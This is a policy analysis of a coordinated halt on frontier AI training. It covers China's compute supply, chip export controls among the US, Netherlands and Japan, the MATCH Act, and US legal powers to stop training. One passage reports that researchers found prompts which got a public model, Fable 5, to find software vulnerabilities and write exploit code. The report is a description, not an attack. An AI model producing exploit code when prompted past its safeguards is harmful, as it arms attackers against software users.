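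There is no public figure for how much computing power China rents. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, an analysis from May 2026, found no cap on what a customer may use remotely, even on Nvidia's newer Blackwell chips, and no sign that cloud providers share their totals with the US government. The best available number is an indirect one from ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, which estimates the country's supply, including rented computing, at 2.8 million H100 equivalents, with a 90% range of 1.8 to 4.8 million, and attributes most of it to domestic companies' chips and remote access.

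Rented chips are the part of China's supply that least threatens a halt, because operators in member countries could end the access in a day. But because of them, China's recent models are better than what it could train once supply denial began. If Alibaba trained its best model on a cluster in Malaysia, the model's quality is poor evidence of what Alibaba could do with the chips it has in China.

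### How far behind Chinese models are

Estimates of how far Chinese models trail American ones varied widely during 2026. On Epoch AI's capability index, the gap has averaged seven months since 2023 and ranged from four to 14. In the spring the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) judged DeepSeek V4 Pro to be about level with GPT-5, released eight months earlier. CAISI saw the gap widening, but an independent index cited by The Decoder showed it roughly constant.

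In July, the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. It trailed only the newest Anthropic and OpenAI models on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index, and Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute said China had caught up, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The state-run China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the performance gap at about 3% in October, the lowest on record.

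By 8 December no Chinese model was in Artificial Analysis's top ten. The best, MiniMax-M4, scored 47, 18 points below Claude Fable 5.2, whereas the gap in January was 4 points, according to Huxiu's *中国模型全部跌出前10，中美的AI差距又拉大了？* (2026). The gap grew partly because the test now gives more weight to unpublished questions and long agentic tasks. But Huxiu also reports that the best American score rose by 7 points in little more than a month while the best Chinese score rose by 1, so US models seem to have pulled away. In late November, Ahmed's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* (2026) put the possible gap at up to nine months. Seven to nine months is a fair estimate for the end of 2026, though it compares only released models.

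If American developers stopped, Chinese developers would not necessarily catch up nine months later, because some of their speed comes from following American developers. In distillation, a developer trains its model on the outputs of a stronger one, which takes far fewer resources than discovering the same abilities independently. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) argues that Chinese laboratories have stayed close largely by distilling American models without permission and evading chip controls. Anthropic competes with these laboratories, so it has an interest in that explanation, but there is some outside support for it. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3 fell well behind US models at exploiting software flaws and suggests distillation as a possible reason, since copying can transfer some skills much better than others. However, CAISI measured that weakness on a single benchmark of 41 tasks.

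During a domestic halt, distillation would help outsiders approach the frontier but not move far past it, because there would be no newer American model to copy. To go further, they would need their own experiments and large training runs, so supply denial would hinder them more. If members also restricted access to their existing models, supply denial would have this effect sooner.

Open-weight releases, where a developer publishes the finished model for anyone to download, let developers in any country continue training an existing model at a small fraction of the original cost. A FLOP limit that counts only the new training would miss most of the computation used to produce the result. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute found recent open models performing like closed ones released four to seven months earlier on cybersecurity tasks, down from six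 to ten months through most of 2025. Withholding chips cannot undo a release, but Chinese companies may release fewer open models, since Anthropic sees Chinese laboratories beginning to keep their best models private.

### Could the Gulf states, India or Malaysia host developers who leave?

A developer trying to escape a domestic halt could carry its model weights on a few disks, but it would need a large cluster of chips, a host government willing to protect it, and staff prepared to move. Several countries might be interested in hosting one. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that Malaysia had been on track to become the third-largest data-centre country by 2026, and lists India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates among states whose AI ambitions relied on more computing power. In 2025 SemiAnalysis pointed to very large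 clusters planned in India, Brazil, the Middle East and the Malaysian state of Johor, although most existing and planned capacity outside China was in the United States and its close allies.

Whether these countries could host a developer fleeing the halt depends on the limit the coalition chose. A 100-day training run at 10^25 FLOP would need about 2,900 H100s, which many commercial data centres could supply. A run of the same length at 10^27 FLOP would need the equivalent of 290,000 H100s, and few sites anywhere are that large. The five biggest sites by computing power on Epoch AI's list are all in the United States, and the smallest of them has the equivalent of 769,000 H100s.

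US ownership of data centres abroad would be a further obstacle. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held an estimated 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, and the US government could order them to refuse a customer at any of their sites, including those abroad. A host government could seize the buildings, but it would have to run them without the owner's engineers, spare parts or replacement chips. The Gulf's plans also depend on allied hardware. OpenAI ordered high-bandwidth memory from SK Hynix and Samsung for its Stargate data-centre project in the United Arab Emirates, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*. The war in Iran could also slow construction there. In April 2026, Epoch AI thought a prolonged crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could delay data centres and disrupt Gulf investment in AI.

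None of these countries has a domestic source of advanced AI chips comparable to China's. A developer that relocated to one could therefore do the most harm early, when it would have frontier weights, experienced staff and a working cluster. After several years of supply denial, it would be training on ageing chips. The danger from China instead grows with time, so a coalition preparing for a short halt should worry relatively more about third countries than one preparing for a halt of a decade.

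### How large a run China could do

The binding condition compares the members' limit with the largest training run outsiders could complete. At 40% utilisation, each H100e contributes about 3.5×10^21 FLOP in 100 days. Horinger alone could complete a run of about 2.8×10^26 FLOP in that time, some 14 times GPT-4's total. Assuming China has 3 million H100e, it could reach 10^27 FLOP by pooling a tenth of them and 10^28 by pooling them all. Across the plausible range for China's stock, pooling everything would give between 0.7×10^28 and 1.7×10^28 FLOP. Each of these totals would be 3.65 times as large if the run lasted a year.

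The 40 per cent figure may overstate what Chinese hardware can do. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek tried to train its R2 model on Huawei's Ascend chips but could not complete a run, even with Huawei's engineers on site, and went back to Nvidia. More recently, the Chinese company Meituan said it had trained a trillion-parameter model on 50,000 domestic accelerators. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* examines whether this is plausible. If Meituan's claim is true, Chinese chips can already support serious training, though it is unclear how efficiently.

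The table below projects two cases, which differ in how Chinese factories cope with a full cutoff. Both start from 3 million H100e in China at the end of 2026. In the first, output stays at 500,000 H100e a year, the level China can reach in 2026 without foreign memory. In the second, Chinese toolmakers replace what the allies withhold, and production follows Epoch AI's higher forecasts, with some allowance for designers other than Huawei. Output is then 1 million H100e in the first year, 1.5 million in the second, 4 million in the third and 15 million in each of the next two. The third- and fifth-year figures are guesses that fit the forecasts on either side or extend them. Both cases leave out leakage and chips that fail.

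The last column compares China with Colossus 2, a real American cluster that could do about 5×10^27 FLOP in 100 days. A limit at that level would therefore be close to the largest training run that any single site can do now.

| Full supply denial | Chips in China (H100e) | Largest run if China pools them all | Share of chips needed to match Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3 million | 1.0×10^28 | 49% |
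| 1 year, flat output | 3.5 million | 1.2×10^28 | 42% |
| 1 year, substitution succeeds | 4 million | 1.4×10^28 | 37% |
| 3 years, flat output | 4.5 million | 1.6×10^28 | 33% |
| 3 years, substitution succeeds | 9.5 million | 3.3×10^28 | 16% |
| 5 years, flat output | 5.5 million | 1.9×10^28 | 27% |
| 5 years, substitution succeeds | 39.5 million | 1.4×10^29 | 4% |

On the cautious assumption that outsiders pool every chip, a limit of 5×10^27 would not constrain China even on the first day. To exceed it in practice, China would have to take half its AI chips from their current users and link them across dozens of sites, which looks very hard for at least the first year. After five years, it would still need more than a quarter of its chips if output stayed flat, but only 4% if substitution succeeded. In that second case, a halt at today's frontier would have stopped constraining China even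 earlier, probably in the fourth year.

A limit of 2×10^28 FLOP would hold for five years in the flat case, even if China pooled all its computing power. That is about four times what Colossus 2 could do in 100 days, so members would be promising to stop somewhat above the present frontier. These estimates leave out better algorithms. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the slow end of the range given earlier, then after three years Chinese developers could do with a given amount of computing power what would take 27 times as much today.

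The first-year figures depend mainly on the existing stock of chips, and on the smuggling and licensing decisions that built it, and barely on Chinese factories. By the fifth year the two cases differ sevenfold, and nearly all of that difference depends on whether China can build memory and logic factories without allied tools.

### Do controls preserve a lead or speed up substitution?

Washington has restricted chip exports to China since 2022, so there is some experience to draw on, though people read it in opposite ways.

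Anthropic makes the strongest case that export controls work. China launched its major semiconductor programmes, including Made in China 2025, years before the controls, and despite the spending it still cannot make enough advanced chips. Executives at leading Chinese laboratories say a shortage of computing power is one of their main constraints. Better algorithms don't make up for the shortage, because finding them takes many experiments, which also need chips. Anthropic thinks the United States might secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if it closed off smuggling, foreign data centres and distillation. Epoch AI, which does not sell models, agrees that controls have made progress "far harder, slower, and more expensive" for Huawei and expects its chips to stay three to four years behind Nvidia's until at least 2030.

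Critics reply that the controls have given Chinese chipmakers the customers they lacked. A Chinese laboratory that could buy Nvidia chips would have little reason to use Huawei's less mature software. When it has to use Huawei's Ascend chips, it finds faults that Huawei then fixes, which makes the chips easier for the next laboratory to use. Epoch AI accepts that this loop could improve Huawei's chips faster than their specifications suggest, but considers the process to be at an early stage. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* reports that Chinese chips already run popular models and are beginning to train new ones. Liao, in *Do Not Underestimate Jensen Huang’s Judgment*, argues that comparing single chips is misleading because Huawei can link thousands of weaker ones into a single system. CSIS warns that restricting third countries as well could drive them towards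 a rival, China-centred set of chips and open models.

Controls can reduce China's computing power now and raise its capacity to make chips later, so the two readings conflict less than they seem to. The success of a halt depends on when the second effect overtakes the first. Huawei's output can nearly double in a year and still be 4% of Nvidia's. But during a halt the limit would stay fixed while China's production grew, so replacing foreign chips with domestic ones at a pace that hardly matters in a race could defeat a halt within a few years.

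It is hard to tell from China's progress alone how much the controls contributed, because Beijing wanted self-sufficiency anyway. Chip-bonding machines offer a rough comparison, since most are not subject to export controls. The Chinese company Naura has built one anyway, which suggests that China would pursue substitutes even without controls. Chinese customers also kept buying abroad, and their share of Besi's revenue rose from roughly 27% in the first half of 2025 to 45% in the last quarter, according to Epoch AI. Chinese firms therefore seem to develop their own tools while also buying foreign ones where they are available, and cutting off imports would probably add some urgency to that development.

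Better evidence should come in 2027, after the stockpile of foreign HBM runs out. If Huawei's output falls towards 500,000 H100e, memory controls are working and the flat case looks more realistic. If output keeps growing without a rise in smuggling, CXMT is replacing Korean memory faster than Epoch AI expects. Analysts could also watch whether a Chinese developer trains a near-frontier model in China entirely on domestic chips, then chooses to do so again when Nvidia chips are available. Epoch AI expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for at least the next few years. Chip purchases would be a poor test of that preference, because Beijing has restricted imports of the H20 and banned foreign AI chips from state-funded data centres.

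For a halt of five years or more, the most informative evidence would be a Chinese factory making advanced logic or HBM in volume without allied tools, parts or servicing. The first deliveries of Chinese-made immersion lithography machines are a step towards one. Until such a factory has run for about a year at a reasonable yield, the table's flat case deserves more weight than its substitution case for the first three years, and neither deserves much confidence for the fifth.

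## How Dutch and Japanese export controls came to match US rules

To keep China from equipping an advanced chip factory, every ally that makes the tools must stop selling them there. The United States, the Netherlands and Japan partly did this between 2019 and 2023 by moving from separate export rules to roughly matching ones. Their experience is the best available evidence of how quickly allies can jointly restrict a critical supply and what persuades them to try.

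### The EUV block and the US rules of October 2022

The first Dutch restriction, which kept EUV lithography machines out of China, needed no new regulation. The Netherlands belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, a group of 42 states that keep a common list of goods with both civilian and military uses. Members require an export licence for listed goods, and each decides alone whether to grant it. The list includes lithography machines that use light shorter than 193 nanometres or can print features of 45 nanometres or less. EUV machines meet both tests, so the Dutch government could block their export to China by withholding licences. CSIS's *Clues to the U.S.-Dutch-Japanese Semiconductor Export Controls Deal* dates that decision to 2019, and Mayer Brown's *Japan and the Netherlands Agree to New Restrictions on Exports* (2023) dates it to 2018. According to Stanciuc's *Netherlands calls US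 bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable* (2026), ASML has never shipped an EUV machine to China.

Immersion DUV machines fall just outside the list. Their light is exactly 193 nanometres, and the list calculates their finest detail from the Rayleigh formula with k₁ fixed at 0.35:

0.35 × 193 ÷ 1.35 ≈ 50 nanometres

CSIS points out that this calculation ignores the repeated exposures that let chipmakers print finer patterns with the same machine. Stopping immersion sales would therefore require a new rule. That rule could not come from the Wassenaar Arrangement, because its members amend its control list by consensus and Russia is a member.

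On 7 October 2022 the US government restricted sales to Chinese factories that make advanced chips, meaning logic chips at 16 nanometres or below, working memory at 18 nanometres or below, and flash storage with 128 layers or more. It also listed 11 types of tool that only such factories need and that nobody outside the United States could replace. Chinese-owned companies that applied to buy one could expect a refusal. Restrictions on general-purpose tools depended on the factory, so American toolmakers could no longer supply the plants where SMIC made 14-nanometre chips but could still sell general-purpose tools to its 28-nanometre plants.

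The United States acted before its allies had agreed to anything. According to CSIS, it did so because Chinese chipmakers were buying equipment as fast as they could in expectation of controls, and because US officials wanted to show that they would bear the costs they were asking others to bear. The risk was that allied companies would replace the American suppliers. Dutch and Japanese companies had mostly stayed out of the tool categories that American companies dominate, because developing rival products would cost billions for a small share of the market. With American companies shut out of China, that investment might become profitable. CSIS thought China would probably need decades to replace the American tools on its own, but perhaps only a year or two with Dutch or Japanese help. The estimate of decades may be too long, since a Shanghai company reportedly began mass-producing immersion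 lithography machines within four years.

### How US rules apply to goods made abroad

The US government wanted the Netherlands and Japan to restrict exports of immersion lithography equipment and to stop their companies from selling substitutes for the tools American companies no longer sold. It also had some power to impose these restrictions without the two countries' agreement.

US export controls cover American goods anywhere in the world, and they extend to foreign-made goods in two ways. Under the *de minimis* rule, a foreign product is subject to US controls if controlled American content exceeds a set share of its value, normally 25% for exports to China. The foreign direct product rule can apply even to a product with no American content, if a company abroad makes it directly from specified US technology or software, or in a plant whose essential equipment derives from them. For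 example, if a Taiwanese factory uses Californian etching machines to make a processor for a Chinese customer, the US government can require a licence for the sale. A factory that ships without one risks fines and the loss of its American suppliers.

The October 2022 rules expanded this power over advanced chips and over sales to certain Chinese companies. According to Mayer Brown, the expansion covered key third-country suppliers to China's chip industry. Taiwan's government publicly said it would support enforcement. The rules did not yet apply to Dutch lithography machines, but ASML had reason to worry that a later version would, because the company makes the light sources for its DUV machines in San Diego.

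### From an unpublished understanding to two lists

On 27 January 2023, Japan and the Netherlands agreed with the United States to restrict exports of advanced chipmaking equipment to China. None of the three published the terms. Some officials told CSIS that "understanding" was a better word than "deal" because some details were still unsettled. Japan and the Netherlands feared Chinese retaliation, which Mayer Brown reports was one reason each wrote its own regulation instead of adopting the American one.

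The Dutch trade minister, Liesje Schreinemacher, gave the first official details in a letter to parliament on 8 March. According to JD Supra, the Netherlands would set up a national control list covering only the most advanced technology. Officials would judge each licence application against three aims: keeping Dutch goods out of unwanted uses, such as military ones, avoiding long-term strategic dependence, and maintaining Dutch technological leadership.

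Japan announced a list of 23 types of equipment on 31 March, which took effect on 23 July. The Netherlands published its list on 30 June, to take effect on 1 September. On 3 July, China announced export controls on gallium and germanium.

| | United States, October 2022 | Japan, July 2023 | Netherlands, September 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tools listed | 11 types, mainly for depositing thin films | 23 types, for cleaning, deposition, heat treatment, lithography, etching and inspection | Newer immersion lithography machines, some deposition tools, and protective covers for EUV masks |
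| Rule based on the factory | Yes, covering any US item that an advanced Chinese factory would use | No | No |
| Country named | China | None, but simpler licensing for 42 countries and regions | None; a licence for any destination outside the EU |
| Applications from Chinese-owned companies | Presumption of denial | Case by case | Case by case |

The lists name different machines partly because each country's companies make different ones. The difference in the second row caused more trouble. An American company could not sell even a general-purpose tool to SMIC's most advanced plants, but a Dutch or Japanese company could sell them any tool not on its own government's list.

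The Dutch list also covered only some of ASML's immersion machines. It applied to those that could align each printed layer with the one below to within 1.5 nanometres, a measure known as overlay. These were the NXT:2000i and later models. ASML could still sell the older NXT:1970i and NXT:1980i without a Dutch licence, although chipmakers can use both to make 7-nanometre chips.

### What China bought in the meantime

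Japan's rule took effect 289 days after the American one, and the Dutch rule 329 days after. In practice the Dutch delay was longer, because the government licensed ASML to ship some of the newly listed machines until the end of 2023, almost 15 months after the US rule. Schreinemacher's letter also gave Chinese buyers nearly six months' notice before the Dutch list took effect.

Over those months China became ASML's largest market. According to ASML's quarterly results, Chinese customers accounted for 8% of its machine sales in the first quarter of 2023, 24% in the second and 46% in the third. Its quarterly machine sales to them rose from about €0.4 billion to €2.4 billion. The industry association SEMI put spending on chipmaking equipment in China at $28.3 billion in 2022 and $36.6 billion in 2023, although world spending fell slightly in 2023.

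Stockpiling explains only part of China's heavy buying. ASML said that most of its 2023 deliveries to China filled orders from 2021 and 2022, which it could meet because customers elsewhere had postponed theirs. Many of the machines went to factories making older kinds of chip. Chinese spending kept rising after the controls took effect and reached $49.6 billion in 2024, so buyers were not just racing to beat the 2023 deadlines. They could still buy older models legally, and they had good reason to expect tighter rules later. Park adds that equipment exports to China surged before the United States persuaded Japan to act, so heavy buying was a reason for the controls as well as a response to them.

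Chipmaking tools add to chip output slowly, so a year of extra purchases would matter mainly in a long halt. A similar delay in controlling finished chips would be worse. Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia will ship more than 22 million H100 equivalents in 2026. If China received a tenth of those shipments for 329 days, it would gain about 2 million H100 equivalents, two-thirds of the 3 million it probably has now. Existing US chip controls rule out most such sales, but Washington can license them. A coalition would need to have those controls firmly in place before negotiating anything else.

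### Why The Hague acted without a common EU position

The US government first tried to win over the Dutch through the EU-US Trade and Technology Council. According to van Gerven's *US-Dutch 'deal' on export controls reeks of coercion* (2023), that could not work because the EU has no say over its members' national security. The US then tried the Wassenaar Arrangement, but the Netherlands was unwilling to sign an agreement that singled out China.

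A common EU control would also have been slow. According to CSIS, new EU export controls required unanimity among the member states, which they had rarely reached outside the response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine. But EU law lets a member state control unlisted goods on grounds of public security, so the Dutch could act without the agreement of the other 26 governments.

Mathieu Duchâtel of the Institut Montaigne, a French think tank, argued that the Dutch should make the controls European because acting alone left the Netherlands more exposed to Chinese retaliation, and because other EU members supply ASML and so had a stake in the decision. The European Commission said in March 2023 that it was ready to work on a common approach. The EU added some chipmaking equipment to its own control list in late 2025, more than two years after the Dutch rule. If a coalition halt had to wait that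 long for a common EU position, outsiders would have far more time to prepare than they had in 2023. The Netherlands would therefore probably need to move first again.

### Shared concern or coercion?

CSIS credits the January understanding to patient diplomacy among governments with similar worries. A fair amount of evidence supports this view. The Dutch had blocked EUV sales years before the October rules, and their prime minister, Mark Rutte, wrote in February 2023 that this would be "the century of democracy", not China's. Britain reportedly supported the controls, and according to JD Supra, Arm had already stopped exporting certain advanced products to China because it expected the British government to refuse licences.

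van Gerven, who draws on reporting by Politico, thinks the Dutch had little choice. The foreign direct product rule hung over the talks, so the Netherlands could either write its own controls, perhaps with some wiggle room, or watch the United States block ASML's exports directly. (The article treats the 25% threshold as part of that rule, though it belongs to the separate *de minimis* rule. The threat to ASML was much the same either way.)

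Much of this evidence fits both accounts, because a government would have controlled immersion machines whether it shared American fears or only wanted to keep Washington from controlling them itself. The timing fits the second account better. A US national commission on AI recommended in 2021 that the Netherlands and Japan refuse to sell immersion machines to China. The Dutch could have used their national powers then, but waited until the United States had acted and was pressing them to follow. The scope of their list also fits the second account better, since it left out two models that are good enough for 7-nanometre chips.

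But pressure alone explains the EUV block less well. That restriction has lasted through several Dutch governments, even though it keeps ASML from selling its best product in a large market, and no Dutch leader is campaigning to lift it. American officials also lobbied for the block, so it was not purely a Dutch idea. Most plausibly, the Dutch accepted the aim of keeping the most advanced tools from China, while American leverage determined when they restricted immersion machines and probably how far they went. Japan is harder to judge. Park reports controversy in Tokyo over whether following Washington would provoke Beijing and hurt Japanese companies, which suggests reluctance about the consequences but is little evidence of whether Japan shared the goal.

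### Alignment since 2023

In October 2023 the United States extended its own export rules to the two older ASML models. For machines of that class bound for advanced Chinese factories, it cut the *de minimis* threshold from 25% to zero, so any controlled American content would bring a machine under US rules. The change did not apply if the exporting country had its own controls on the machine. The Netherlands added both models to its control list in September 2024. That kept the restriction the United States wanted but returned licensing decisions to the Dutch government, so ASML then applied to The Hague for licences instead of Washington.

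Japan also extended its export control list in 2024 to cover equipment including scanning electron microscopes, which chipmakers use to inspect chips, and made further additions in 2025. The Netherlands added more measuring and inspection equipment to its own list in April 2025.

The United States rewarded this cooperation in its December 2024 rules, which extended the foreign direct product rule to a wide range of chipmaking tools made abroad but exempted exports from more than 30 countries, including Japan and the Netherlands. The Dutch and Japanese governments therefore kept control of their own licensing. South Korea and Taiwan were not exempt. The same package restricted high-bandwidth memory (HBM), and those restrictions applied directly to HBM that SK Hynix and Samsung make in South Korea.

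The allies have disagreed more persistently about servicing. In March 2024 Alan Estevez, then the US official in charge of export controls, said the United States was asking allies to stop maintaining some of the equipment already in China. FDD Action (2026), the advocacy arm of a hawkish Washington think tank, argues that ending servicing and tightening sales of the best DUV machines could make Huawei's existing machines obsolete within a few years. The Dutch require licences for some parts and software, but ASML still services machines in China. In the Dutch government's view, a ban would mean abandoning customers who bought their machines legally, often with a service contract.

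### The MATCH Act

Members of Congress from both parties introduced the MATCH Act in April 2026 to close the remaining gaps. In Senate Democrats' *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act*, the bill's Republican sponsor, Pete Ricketts, complained that US restrictions on chipmaking tools are stronger than those of close allies and that this "puts American companies last". The bill would turn the bargain over ASML's older machines into a general rule with a deadline.

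The version introduced in April would give allies 150 days to match US controls, Stanciuc reports. A longer text appeared in June, when Baumgartner (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, proposed adding the measure to the House defence bill. It sets out a timetable that starts when the bill becomes law:

- **By day 90**, US officials identify the "key chokepoint" equipment, along with the Chinese factories that make advanced chips.
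- **By day 120**, they report to Congress on their talks with allies, including any further incentives that allies might need.
- **By day 240**, they either certify that every supplier country has adopted controls with the same practical effect, or name those that have not. The United States then imposes its own controls on exports from the countries named, and requires licences for servicing.

Officials could extend the last deadline once, by up to 60 days, if an ally was taking verifiable steps to comply. They would have to certify that the extension was worth the risk of China stockpiling equipment in the meantime, and explain what they had done to prevent stockpiling. The full 300 days would be slightly longer than Japan took in 2023 and about a month shorter than the Netherlands took, so the bill would mainly make the consequence of missing the deadline certain and would not necessarily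 speed up alignment much.

The June text can cover a foreign machine that has any controlled American content, or that contains a chip presumed to have been made with US technology, software or equipment, as almost any modern machine does. US officials could also act indirectly by restricting the use of American components that ASML needs. Once an ally had matched the US controls, US officials could lift them for that ally's exports, but would have to restore them if the ally later weakened its rules. ChinaTalk expects a statute to make US policy much harder to reverse than controls that each administration can change at will. That might reassure allies who fear that Washington will relax its own restrictions after they have tightened theirs, though only to a limited extent, because the June version would expire after five years.

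Allied governments have publicly objected to the US MATCH Act. The Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, said in November that the Netherlands "will not be dictated to" (Quell, *Trade minister hits out at US bill to curb ASML sales*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten, standing beside the French president, called the bill "extremely unwise" (The Hague Insider, *Dutch Prime Minister Jetten calls US MATCH Act chip restrictions 'extremely unwise'*, 2026). Germany, France, Belgium, Portugal and Sweden backed the Dutch at a meeting of EU trade ministers on 30 November. The EU's trade commissioner, Maroš Šefčovič, said, "Controls between allies must be agreed, not imposed," according to a Politico report cited in Xinhua's *European allies oppose U.S. chip export control bill* (2026). He also said the EU was ready to deepen coordination with Washington on an equal footing.

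That offer suggests European governments might accept some further controls if they could negotiate them. But the dispute is about money as well as sovereignty. Sjoerdsma told the Dutch parliament that ASML might be unable to do business in China at all under the bill, and ASML's finance chief, Roger Dassen, has argued that limiting sales would only make Chinese rivals build their own tools faster. In 2023 the American threat stayed mostly private, so the Dutch could present the outcome as their own policy. A public deadline in a US statute would make that much harder, even if the resulting controls were similar.

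Congress had not passed the MATCH Act by 8 December 2026. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a version in April, and supporters have since tried to attach it to the annual defence bill, which Congress has passed every year for decades. Senate Banking Committee chair Tim Scott backed that plan on 3 December, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last one needed, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). But within days, Democratic senator Ruben Gallego said that the MATCH Act was too broad and might slip into 2027, according to IO+'s *U.S. law affecting ASML may be postponed until 2027* (2026). Sjoerdsma was due in Washington that week to argue against the act.

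### Why a halt would ask much more of members

The 2023 controls restricted some Dutch and Japanese sales to one rival, China. ASML's revenue from China still rose that year because the company could deliver older machines and those it already had licences for. The much stricter MATCH Act would put up to $9 billion of ASML's sales at risk, according to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026). Losing that much would be serious for ASML, but its customers outside China could keep growing.

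CSIS hoped in 2023 that toolmakers might avoid any overall loss, because the United States, Europe, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan were all subsidising new factories that would need machines. Under a coalition halt, toolmakers could no longer count on those sales to replace the ones they lost in China. Developers in member countries would stop buying chips for frontier training, so TSMC and the memory makers would need fewer new machines just as the Chinese market closed. Some demand would remain, because companies would still need chips to run existing models.

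A halt would also restrict companies that the 2023 controls did not. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could keep training larger models while ASML lost Chinese orders, and if the controls worked, the three companies' lead over Chinese developers would grow. Governments could therefore defend the controls as a way to stay ahead. Maintaining Dutch technological leadership was one of Schreinemacher's three aims, and it counts against a halt because the leading countries would have to stop advancing.

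American leverage would not be enough to secure a coordinated halt. Through the foreign direct product rule, Washington can restrict what allies sell to outsiders, and it could threaten to withhold chips from a French or British developer that carried on training. But no ally has a similar rule to use against the United States, where most of the frontier developers are. To press Washington into a halt, the Netherlands or Taiwan would have to threaten to withhold EUV machines or processors, at great cost to its own largest company.

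## Which laws would let each jurisdiction stop development

A government that wants to join a halt needs a law that lets it act. All seven jurisdictions can restrict exports of chips or chipmaking tools, but none has a statute written to stop a company from training a model. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) reviews 40 AI governance instruments from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and finds binding stopping powers in only seven of them. The paper focuses mainly on stopping systems already in operation, which is a more familiar legal problem than stopping a training run.

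### American powers over training at home

No US statute expressly authorizes anyone to halt AI development. President Trump's executive order on AI of 2 June 2026 doesn't provide that authority either, because its section on frontier models disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing. To stop American developers without going to Congress, an administration would have to rely on a broad reading of an older law.

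The most likely US law is the Defense Production Act, a Korean War statute that lets the president direct private industry for national defence. LawAI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*, a memo from a legal research institute, describes two ways to use it. The government could allocate scarce AI chips only to companies that meet its conditions, or it could order companies that don't meet them to prioritize other work. LawAI thinks this would be unprecedentedly aggressive. No administration has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and during the covid pandemic officials used the Act to increase, rather than limit, production of masks and ventilators. Ball and Frazier (2026), in *Kicking the Tires*, doubt that the Act even lets the president force developers to submit models for testing. If they are right, the Act would provide even less support for an order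 to stop training.

The Act is also temporary. Lawfare gave its expiry date as September 2026. The Senate Appropriations Committee's August draft of a stopgap funding bill (2026) included an extension, and the president signed the stopgap on 2 September. It funds the government only until 11 December, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill H.R. 6500 Signed into Law* (2026).

The US president's emergency powers are less suited to stopping development. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) lets the president block transactions that involve a foreign country or national, in response to a threat that comes largely from abroad. A training run in Texas by an American company on its own chips involves no such transaction. Section 606(c) of the Communications Act lets the president shut down certain electronic devices in a national emergency, and LawAI thinks the definition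 might cover the computers in a data centre. But the devices must be ones that could serve as navigational aids, and no president has ever used the section.

A halt that developers agreed to would be much easier to defend. Under section 708 of the Defense Production Act, the president can approve voluntary agreements between companies, which then have a defence against antitrust suits. LawAI lists agreements to pause training runs, or to pace their growth, among the possible uses. Companies sometimes comply with requests that have no legal force, as OpenAI did when it delayed its GPT-5.6 model in June 2026 at the government's request. But a voluntary agreement would not bind a developer that declined to sign.

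The US government has far more power over exports. The Commerce Department can put an item on its control list and require a licence to export it to any destination, including allies. In January 2025 it issued a rule that capped chip exports country by country and controlled model weights, though the Trump administration scrapped the rule within months. Commerce can also restrict servicing, as it already does by limiting American support for China's advanced chip factories.

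These export powers could also slow domestic training. US rules treat the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the country as an export to that person's home country. Controlling a model's weights would therefore deny access to any employee who was neither a citizen nor a permanent resident, as Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. That would badly hurt a laboratory, but its remaining staff could continue training.

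### The directive of June 2026

The order that took Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline is the best evidence of how fast the US government can act against a frontier model. Anthropic had released both on 9 June. They shared an underlying model, but Fable 5 was public and had stronger safeguards, while only vetted cyber-defenders could use Mythos 5.

The trigger was a report from researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. They had found prompts that got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, said the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic considered the finding minor. Its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that every model the company tested, including its much weaker Haiku 4.5, could produce the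 same exploit.

Commerce's letter reached the company at 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June and gave it about 90 minutes to comply, according to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026). Officials could act this quickly because they used an "is informed" letter, which requires no public consultation and tells one company that it now needs an export licence. Commerce often sends such letters to chip companies, but Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* called the breadth of this one unprecedented.

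The letter cited two legal grounds, which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out. The first was a provision of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The second was a regulation on goods that might reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lawyers found several problems:

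- The military-intelligence rule names particular countries, but the order covered every foreign national in the world, Canadians and Britons included.
- Commerce had published three opinions, in 2009, 2011 and 2014, that using cloud software remotely is not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to bring remote access under export controls, which suggests that its members thought Commerce lacked that power.
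- A user of Fable 5 sees only its answers, never its weights or code. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers it a stretch to call this a release of the technology. Commerce could point to the risk of distillation, but its own rules let foreigners in the United States have finished software even though they might reverse-engineer it.
- Four House members, two from each party, asked in a letter published by Rep. Liccardo's office (2026) whether Commerce had skipped the interagency review and public notice that the 2018 Act requires.

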